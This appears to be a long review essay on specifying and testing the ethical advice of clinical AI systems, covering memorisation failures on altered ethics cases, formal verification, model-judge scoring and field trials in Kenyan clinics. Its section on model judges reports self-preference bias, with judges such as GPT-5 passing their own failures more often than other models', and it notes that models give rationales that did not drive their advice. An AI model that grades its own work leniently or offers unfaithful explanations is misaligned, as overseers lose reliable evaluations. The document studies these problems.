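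They would also build values into the machine's reasoning and give them priority over its practical goals. Some of these values, such as being trusted, would depend on people's opinions. Trust is measurable because people can report whether they trust a system, but a system might also earn a clinician's trust by agreeing with her.

Values need interpreting as well. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who will die unless he takes insulin belonging to Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life but goes against Carla's life and her property rights. If Hal's life ranks highest, the program tells him to take the insulin. If the two lives rank equally and above property, the effects on the lives cancel out, so the program decides on property alone and tells him to leave it. People who ranked the lives equally might not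 expect property rights to determine whether Hal lives.

### Altered cases and language models

A famous scenario may appear many times in a language model's training data. The model can then answer it correctly from memory but fail when a decisive fact changes.

Soffer and colleagues tested this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, published in July 2025. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, they gave several commercial models altered versions of well-known puzzles and ethics cases. In one case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed it to say that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, though there was none. In a riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "he's my son", and the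 surgeon turns out to be his mother. The researchers changed it to say that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

Other tests on models of that period and earlier found the same weakness. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the two campaigns about equally. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues made 149 altered versions of 25 classic logic puzzles. The leading models solved almost all the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. They often repeated the remembered solution or gave a rationale that no longer fitted the puzzle.

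Newer models had the same weakness. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They were right on 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants were right on 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively.

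Memorization seems to explain much of this. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle, some could reproduce much of the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

These figures may not apply directly to clinical advice, because the questions were riddles and the researchers tested every model without extended reasoning, which might have helped it notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 91% of all the questions, so the weakness is not universal. No one seems to have published a repeat of Soffer and colleagues' medical cases on 2026 models, so we don't know whether current models would still override a refusal that nobody had made, though this would be easy to test.

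For now, a hospital should be wary of testing a model only on casebook scenarios. Religious refusal of treatment is among the most familiar cases in medical ethics, so a model could pass that scenario from memory. It could then advise accepting the refusal of a patient whose notes mention her church but who is actually worried by a rumour from a neighbour.

### Adding exceptions, giving reasons and handing over

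Defenders of scenario-based specification can reply that the list does not have to be complete at the start, because the hospital can add an exception when a new kind of patient exposes a fault. This works well for common situations, but rare ones may not appear for years. If a hospital sees 200 refusals a year and one kind makes up 1 in 500 of them, the chance of meeting that kind is 1 − (499/500)<sup>200</sup>, or about 33%, in the first year and about 70% within three years. The first such patient may also receive the wrong advice, and somebody has to notice the error before the hospital can add an exception.

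A more ambitious reply is that a model can learn the reasons behind verdicts. A model that had learned that the silence rule protects patients from pressure would not flash the risk of death every hour. This is more plausible for language models than it was for MedEthEx, because they can take a panel's explanations as input. But a model's ability to state a reason is weak evidence that the reason guides its advice, as the misplaced rationales in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles show. It is better evidence if the advice changes when the reason no longer applies and stays the same when only superficial details of the case change.

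Developers can also have the system hand unfamiliar cases to a person. This is probably the safest option if the system can recognise them, but the altered transfusion case is dangerous because it looks familiar. Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest median self-reported confidence of the five models (0.95), yet its answers to six of the 60 cases changed between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (0.75), and its valid answers never changed.

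A fixed rule would be more dependable. The system could hand over any patient whose combination of features the panel had not judged. With 50 judged cases and ten yes-or-no features, the rule would apply to at least 974 of the 1,024 possible combinations, but to a much smaller share of patients if the panel had chosen common combinations. The hospital could relax the rule for features it had good evidence to ignore.

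### Measuring carry-over with unseen scenarios

A hospital can measure how well a specification carries over to new patients. It needs a held-out set of scenarios, which nobody used to write or adjust the specification, and a second panel of clinicians and ethicists who took no part in that work. The scenarios should come from consecutive real patients, because a team that invents its own tends to think of situations it has already covered. The second panel should judge each scenario before seeing the system's advice.

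Existing studies use only parts of this design. METHAD's unseen cases came from the same casebooks as its training cases, and its developers' ethics team supplied some of the answers. Mitsuyama and colleagues wrote new cases, which makes memorised answers less likely. But they set no reference answers, so they could not show whether any model was right.

Some of the scenarios should come in pairs, with one version altered. In some pairs, a decisive fact changes, such as whether the patient knows that the rumour is false, and the advice should change with it. In others, only a trivial detail changes, and the advice should stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives instructions for making trivial changes, such as turning a sunny day into a rainy one while leaving relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. The hospital should report the results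 for each kind of pair separately, because a system that always gives the same advice would pass every trivial pair and fail every decisive one.

The system may disagree with the second panel because its specification carried over badly to new scenarios or because the two panels have different views. To find out which, the original panel should judge the held-out scenarios too, with the specification left unchanged. Suppose the system matches the second panel on 80 of 100 scenarios. If the original panel agrees with the system on 15 of the other 20, the two panels disagree on those 15. On the remaining five, the system departed from the original panel's judgment. The hospital should also check the 80 matches, because the original panel may disagree with both the system and the second panel there.

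With 100 scenarios, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 scenarios. Rare but serious errors are harder to rule out. If the system never advises treating a competent patient against her will in 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Once the team uses a failure to improve the specification, that scenario is no longer held out, so the team needs new scenarios to test the next version.

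## Can a system be shown to follow its specification?

Testing a system on held-out scenarios cannot rule out rare but serious errors. For some software, a formal proof can cover every case the rules can describe. Where no proof is possible, testers can compare the system's advice with that of experts or have a language model score it.

### Searching a rule set for faults

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) checks rules for a version of the refusal case in which a competent adult refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot has two inputs, the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, each rated from 0 to 10. Three fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly met, turn these inputs into a risk of physical harm. Under three more rules, the robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium,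 and tries again now if it is high.

Dyoub and Lisi split these into 12 simpler rules and draw them as a Petri net, a diagram made of circles and bars. Each circle stands for a statement, such as "risk is low", and each bar for a rule. A token in a circle means the statement holds. When all the circles leading into a bar have tokens, the rule fires and puts a token in the circle for its conclusion. For example, if "severity is low" and "mental condition is good" have tokens, one rule puts a token in "risk is low", and another then puts one in "accept".

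They trace the sequences in which rules can fire and record them in a graph, which can reveal four kinds of fault:

- If a rule is missing, some statement or rule never appears in the graph.
- If rules contradict each other, incompatible statements such as "accept" and "try again now" hold together.
- If rules are circular, the graph contains a loop.
- If a rule is redundant, it appears underlined.

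The 12 rules had none of these faults. Dyoub and Lisi then compared them with a reference model built with domain experts and found two problems. The rules lacked the experts' third input, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They also lacked the experts' rule to try again later if the immediate risk was low but the long-term consequences were not.

After adding both, Dyoub and Lisi checked how strongly the rules supported the expected conclusions. Each rule has a certainty factor, which is multiplied by the strength of the rule's weakest condition to give the strength of its conclusion. For a patient whose severity was "high" to degree 0.9 and whose mental condition was "bad" to degree 0.8, the weaker condition (0.8) times the rule's certainty factor (0.9) gave "risk is high" a strength of 0.72, just above the 0.7 that the experts required. In a second example, "try again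 later" also needed more than 0.7 but reached only 0.64. The calculation leaves out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, which would lower the result to 0.51.

Even the experts' model produces bad recommendations in the refusal case. The religious patient has a dangerous infection and a sound mind, so the rules classify her as medium risk and have the robot try again later. The recommendation is the same for the patient who believes a rumour, because neither model has an input for a patient's reasons or understanding. Checking the rules against the experts' model could not reveal this fault, because both have it.

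### Checking the design and enforcing the rules

Software can also fail to follow a sound set of rules. Engineers use model checking to look for such failures before the system is put into use. They describe the design in a formal language, and a program searches everything the design could do for a sequence of events that breaks a rule.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example from the ALMI care robot, which must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. In one possible design, the engineers mistakenly gave the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The model checker returned a counterexample in which the robot is fetching ingredients when it detects the fall. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call for help, so it misses the deadline by a minute.

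The same method would work for the 24-hour silence rule in the refusal case. Suppose the hospital's software resends any alert that nobody acknowledges within 12 hours. A model checker would find the sequence in which the patient refuses, nobody acknowledges the alert, and the system repeats its recommendation 12 hours later. A tester who looked only at the system's first response would miss the repeat.

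If the model checker finds no violation, the result holds for every sequence of events that the model allows. It may not hold for the installed software, which can differ from the model. Calinescu and colleagues point to tools that generate code directly from a checked model, which makes such differences less likely. A hospital that later changed a setting would still need to repeat the check.

Another approach is runtime enforcement, in which a separate program applies the rules while the system operates. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercise and meals. One of the robot's nine SLEEC rules covers a patient who asks for food outside mealtimes. The robot must explain why she can't eat yet, but if her glucose is low, it must instead give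 her an approved snack and inform the nurse. The enforcement program monitors such conditions, works out what the rules require, and overrides whatever the robot had planned.

In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the program selected the required action every time. It added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 93 milliseconds. In larger, artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would make evaluation take about four times as long. A clinician waiting for advice would still not notice the delay with any rule set of realistic size.

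The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good, because De Sanctis and colleagues took the expected actions from the same rules. They also simulated the robot's sensor readings, so the tests could not reveal errors in perception. The silence rule would need time limits, which their humanoid prototype does not yet enforce.

### When a correct rule gets a wrong input

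In the illustrative rules for the refusal case, the system must advise a capacity assessment whenever the measure "capacityInDoubt" is true. A proof could show that the system always does this, but not that the measure correctly identifies the patients whose capacity is in doubt.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 1,000 patients refuse treatment and 50 of them lack capacity. A detector sets the value of the capacity measure, and it is right 90% of the time both for patients who lack capacity and for those who have it.

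| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system always follows the rule, yet 95 of its 140 flags, or about two-thirds, are wrong because few of the patients lack capacity. If 200 of them lacked capacity, the same detector would flag 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so less than a third of the flags would be wrong.

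The 95 patients face a needless assessment, which takes a clinician's time and may feel like a penalty for disagreeing with the doctor. The five the detector misses are probably worse off, because the system may advise recording refusals they were not able to make. As with an alert threshold, a more sensitive setting would miss fewer patients but wrongly flag more.

A detector that is 90% accurate overall can also perform poorly for a small group. Suppose 100 of the 950 patients with capacity have a psychiatric diagnosis. The detector could wrongly flag 50 of them and only 45 of the other 850 without changing the totals in the table.

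The hospital therefore has to measure the detector's accuracy as well as prove that the software follows the rule. Clinicians would assess a sample of patients without seeing the detector's output, and the hospital would compare their assessments with that output separately for each group. The sample must include patients whom the detector did not flag, because otherwise the hospital would not find the five it missed.

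### Comparing the system with experts

A system passes the Andersons' ethical Turing test, as Dyoub and Lisi describe it, if a significant number of its choices match those of an ethicist faced with the same dilemmas. The test requires no access to the system's inner workings, so it can be used on language models as well as rule-based systems. It can also expose bad rules and missing inputs, which a proof of compliance cannot do.

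Its weakness is that the pass mark means little when experts disagree. In a typical VALUEPRISM dilemma, physicians voted 18 to 7, so a system could match a randomly chosen physician at most 72% of the time, by giving the majority's answer. On a 14 to 11 vote, the maximum is 56%. With a pass mark of 80%, even a system that always gave the majority's answer would fail on such dilemmas.

A high score on mostly easy cases can be just as misleading. If 95 of 100 test patients are competent and well informed, and the other five are too drowsy to decide, a system that accepts every refusal will score 95% but get all five drowsy patients wrong. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of scenario separately, and compare the system's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Even then, a matching answer doesn't show that the system reached it for a good reason.

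### Scoring with model judges

Experts cannot reread thousands of answers every time a developer updates a model. This is why HealthBench relies on a model judge, GPT-4.1.

The usual measure of how well a judge matches physicians is macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that a physician shares, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge finds. F1 combines them as

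*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met", which makes it stricter than simple agreement. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench's criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but score a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

As a judge on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 has a macro F1 of 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Two later comparisons gave conflicting results on whether model judges do that well. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, model judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674 on a small set of the English cases, while the physicians scored 0.728.

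Matching a physician is not a very high standard here, because physicians disagree with each other. The two physicians who graded each Japanese case agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, about whether an answer had sought the context it needed, which is the judgment the refusal case depends on.

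Changing the judge also changes the scores. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation, but stricter on criteria shared by many conversations. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model tested than a judge aligned with physicians did. A hospital comparing two systems should therefore score both with the same judge.

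A hospital can also test the judge by planting errors in the answers it scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used one model to insert errors into another model's answers and checked whether the rubric scores changed. A hospital could edit an answer to recommend treating a competent patient without her consent, then check whether the judge applies the penalty.

Several judges together can match human scores more closely than one. Yang and colleagues calibrated MedConstBench's panel of nine judges against the average scores that three human annotators gave to 100 answers. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.59 for a single judge and 0.76 for the panel, close to the 0.79 between the annotators themselves. The average error on the two-point scale was 0.40 for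 a single judge and 0.26 for the panel.

This is good evidence for using a panel, with some reservations. Yang and colleagues do not state whether the annotators were clinicians or ethicists. The panel's average error of 0.26 is also much larger than the 0.07 gain in average score from the best constitution. Random errors largely cancel out over 400 dilemmas, but a bias shared by all nine judges, such as favouring longer answers, would not.

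*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Part of the comparison used HealthBench, and GPT-5 was among the top performers. According to the *Peer Review File* from *Nature Medicine*, a reviewer objected to the judge-only scoring as "epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge and GPT-5.

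Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single judge with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also had 12 clinicians rate answers to 100 questions that clinicians had asked during routine care. The raters did not know which system had written each answer. On a scale from 1 to 4, the general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while the two clinical products averaged 3.24 and 3.17.

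The reviewer replied that some circularity remained, because the three judges were also the three general-purpose models under test, and that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. Vishwanath and colleagues agreed. Those ratings also have limits, because agreement on individual answers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20), although most ratings were within a point of each other. But all 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical products, so the overall result does not depend on a few clinicians.

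### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to score its own answers more generously than those of other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure it on the criteria that an answer fails. They divide the rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient towards all models. If it passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others', the ratio is 1.5.

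Precise criteria do not remove the bias. On programming tasks, where a computer can check whether each test passes, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on these tests were correct, so the ratio makes the bias sound worse than it is.

On HealthBench, where no such check exists, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five other judges as the standard. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it overestimated its own score by about four points out of 100. Across all the judges, the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. Some judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick with a ratio of 0.71, graded their own responses more harshly than those of other models.

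The bias was stronger for criteria that deduct points, which is a problem for ethics rubrics. In the example rubric for the rumour variant, advising treatment without consent carries a nine-point penalty. If a judge overlooked that violation, the answer's score would rise from 28% to 78%. A hospital should have people check the penalties for serious violations, even if it leaves the rest of the scoring to a model.

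Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Keeping a model off the panel that scores its own answers, as in MedConstBench, is a sensible further precaution.

### Rule-based systems and language models

Much more is open to checking in a rule-based system than in a language model.

| Question | Rule-based system | Language model |
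|---|---|---|
| Can any input lead to forbidden advice? | A model checker can search every case in the design | Testers can try only a sample |
| Will the same input produce the same advice? | Yes, if nobody changes the rules | Often, but testers need repeated runs |
| Why did the system give this advice? | A log can list the rules that fired | The model can give reasons, but they may not be the ones that mattered |
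| Did it have the right facts? | Clinicians can check each measure | Testers can change a fact in the notes and see whether the advice changes |

Repeated runs are an unreliable way to find rare errors. If a model advises pressuring the religious patient in one of every 200 runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in ten runs is 1 − (199/200)<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%. Testers would need about 600 runs of this scenario to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

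A language model's stated reasons cannot fill this gap. A rule-based system's explanation, such as that it advised accepting a refusal because no exception applied, comes from the steps that produced the advice. A language model generates its explanation as further text, which can be sensible even if something else determined the advice. Testers can check that explanation only indirectly, with pairs of altered scenarios.

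A hospital can combine the two kinds of system by having rules select the advice and a language model write the wording. It could then prove that the rules never select "repeat the recommendation" within 24 hours of a refusal. But the model might still write "the patient should reconsider antibiotics urgently" when the rules had selected only "record the refusal". To catch this, the hospital would need another program to compare each draft with the selected advice, and would have to measure that program's error rate, as it would for the capacity detector.

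## What happens when the system is used in a clinic?

A system can give good advice on every test scenario and still help little in a clinic, or even do harm. Clinicians may ignore correct advice because they are busy or have seen too many alerts, or follow wrong advice because the system is usually right. They may also use it in situations its designers did not plan for. For example, a tool built to check prescriptions might keep flagging a missing antibiotic after the patient has refused it.

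Scenario tests score only the system's answer, so they miss what happens when a clinic uses the system. Evidence from real clinics is scarce, and regulators have not always required it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

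### AI Consult in Nairobi

Some of the best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever she finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. She gets a green tick, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge but need not act on.

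*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda set these warning levels. Its staff put examples of red, yellow and green responses into the model's instructions, tested them with clinicians, and revised them. They decided that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert. At first, an incomplete patient history often triggered one too, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy those alerts, so Penda relaxed that threshold. After feedback from clinicians, Penda also stopped the tool from calling for tests that the clinics could not do.

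These were value judgements, like the choice of any alert threshold, and Penda made them with the people who had to work with the alerts. The tool still missed some exceptions. One clinician complained that it flagged injections as red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything up.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The figures imply that about 57% of visits had a treatment error without the tool, and just under 50% with it.

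Installing the tool was not enough to achieve this. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues without it, whose alerts Penda recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who were not acting on alerts, and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

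Scoring officers on unresolved alerts could lead them to pressure patients who refuse treatment. Suppose the tool raises a red alert because a patient with a dangerous infection has no antibiotic. The officer explains the risk, the patient refuses the drug on religious grounds, and the officer rightly accepts the refusal. Unless the tool treats a recorded refusal as a good reason to leave the alert unresolved, the visit lowers the officer's score, which she could raise by pressing the next patient harder. A hospital that tracks unresolved alerts should therefore exclude informed refusals from the count.

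The study has some weaknesses. The physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study showed no clear benefit to patients. After eight days, 3.8% of those seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. One infant died after the tool raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen the alerts, because red alerts did not display reliably at that stage.

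### The randomised trial

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients benefited from AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

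Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread, with one clinic supplying 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

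A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow the rest. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why the good advice had little effect.

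Individual alerts can still matter a great deal. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with an abnormal heart sound whom she would normally have sent home. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Neither study measured whether patients gave informed consent to their treatment, whether clinicians respected refusals, or whether the advice was fair to different groups. Agweyu and colleagues came closest to measuring fairness. They found no sign that the tool's effect on treatment failure varied with age or sex, but a tool with equal effects could still put more pressure on patients in one group than in another.

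Patients also rated their satisfaction, and the median score was 4 in both groups. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for ethical outcomes. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients seem to have been happier when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it.

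The trial also excluded anyone who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity. The drowsy patient in the capacity variant could not have taken part, so even a clearly positive result would have been weak evidence about patients like her.

### Deferring to wrong advice

The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

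The figures show that expertise only partly protects against such mistakes, but not how often they happen in practice, since real products probably make fewer errors than this simulated one. In a 2026 randomised simulation with only 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training greatly reduced the bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. It adds that showing the system's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

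All these experiments measured whether clinicians got the medical answer right, and none measured consent, refusals or fairness. Clinicians may well defer even more to ethical advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and no scan or blood test can confirm that a clinician should stop pressing a patient. If the system wrongly advised recording the misinformed patient's refusal, a tired clinician might record it, and nobody would discover the mistake.

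Timing is one plausible reason that Penda's officers ignored so much good advice while the radiologists followed so much bad advice. AI Consult shows its advice after the officer has entered her decision, when changing it takes effort and may mean correcting what she has just told the patient. The radiologists saw the suggestion before they had decided. If this is right, a hospital has to choose which of these errors it would rather risk. For the refusal case, it could ask the clinician to record whether the patient seems able to decide, then show the system's view and require a short reason if the two differ.

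### An accurate predictor that did not help

An older study of kidney transplant patients suggests that even a tool that outperforms doctors may not improve their decisions. These patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, which leaves them prone to infection. Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023), in *When performance is not enough*, built a model that predicts severe infection within 90 days. Eight doctors in Berlin each estimated the risk for 15 patients without the model, and for 15 others with its prediction and the main factors behind it.

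Roller and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops an infection gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | All doctors | Junior doctors | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.630 | 0.578 | 0.677 |
| With the model | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.615 |

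The model alone scored 0.719. It seems to have helped the junior doctors and hindered the senior ones, but each group had only four doctors and the two rounds used different patients, so chance could explain both changes.

Of the 38 patients who developed infections, the model detected 11 whom the unaided doctors missed, while the doctors detected only two whom the model missed. But the doctors who saw its predictions did not detect any infections beyond those that the model or the unaided doctors had found. Roller and colleagues suggest using the model as a second check that raises an alarm only when the doctor seems to have missed a risk. Penda's experience suggests that clinicians may not act on such an alarm either.

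Part of the trouble was that the model predicted only the risk of infection within 90 days, so an infection on day 91 counted as no infection. Doctors want to know whether to treat a patient now and when to see her next, which a 90-day risk does not settle. They also relied on things that the database records poorly, such as how fit a patient seems or whether she takes her medicine. Records may also leave out a patient's reasons for refusing treatment.

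A 2024 trial with language models had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with access to a model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Silent trials

Before clinicians see any advice, a hospital can run the system on its current patients and record the output without showing it to anyone involved in their care. This is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. Penda used shadow mode to count the alerts that clinicians without the tool would have received.

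A silent trial can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. It had an AUC of 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

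Some ethical faults would show up too. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, see silent trials as a source of local evidence on equity as well as performance and safety. For the refusal case, a hospital could record what the system would have advised for every patient who refused treatment over several months. Reviewers could then check:

- whether the notes contained enough information to tell a religious refusal from a misinformed one
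- how often the system would have repeated its recommendation to a competent patient
- whether it would have questioned the capacity of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis more often than clinicians' own assessments justified

A silent trial cannot show what people do with the advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) notes that hiding a tool's output from radiologists removed the risk of automation bias. Hiding the output also meant the trial could not measure that bias. A silent trial cannot show whether a patient would have felt pressured by a clinician who had just read an alert. It also tests only the first step of a conversation. If the system's hidden advice was to correct a rumour and nobody did, the trial cannot show how the patient would have replied or what the system would have advised next.

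Most silent trials have not looked for ethical faults. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 75 trials and finds that they mostly report technical measures and include little about how people interact with the system or the views of those it affects. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) attributes the wide variation in the trials' methods to a lack of clear guidance.

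Hiding alerts can also put patients at risk. In the Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have AI Consult. The tool had raised several red alerts, but nobody saw them. Hiding them was defensible because Penda did not yet know whether showing alerts would do more good than harm. But a hospital should decide before such a study whether someone outside the comparison will read the most serious alerts and step in.

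### Working through scenarios of use

Experts can also try to foresee how people will respond to a system. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applies a method for this, Z-Inspection, to a tool that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a likely cardiac arrest. The city's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, which meant they missed the chance to tell those callers how to start chest compressions.

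The inspection has three phases. In the first, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team, and decide how much of the tool's surroundings to examine. The Copenhagen team had philosophers, lawyers, engineers, clinicians, social scientists and patient representatives. In the second, the team works through scenarios of the tool in use and lists possible problems in its own words. It then matches each problem to the European Union's four principles and seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and checks the developers' claims. In the third, the team makes recommendations, which may include continued monitoring.

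These scenarios include the people around the system, unlike the ones used to write an ethical specification. Suppose a caller describes what sounds like a faint, and the dispatcher gets an alert for cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts, so she has nothing to weigh against her own impression. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions, but cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of emergency calls, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. The team has to consider whether she should follow the alert, whether an explanation would help or only delay her, and who is to blame if she ignores it and the patient dies.

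A similar exercise for the refusal case might include a junior doctor on a night shift who is afraid to overrule the system, or a screen that shows "capacity in doubt" where the patient can read it. Testing the system's answers would not reveal either problem.

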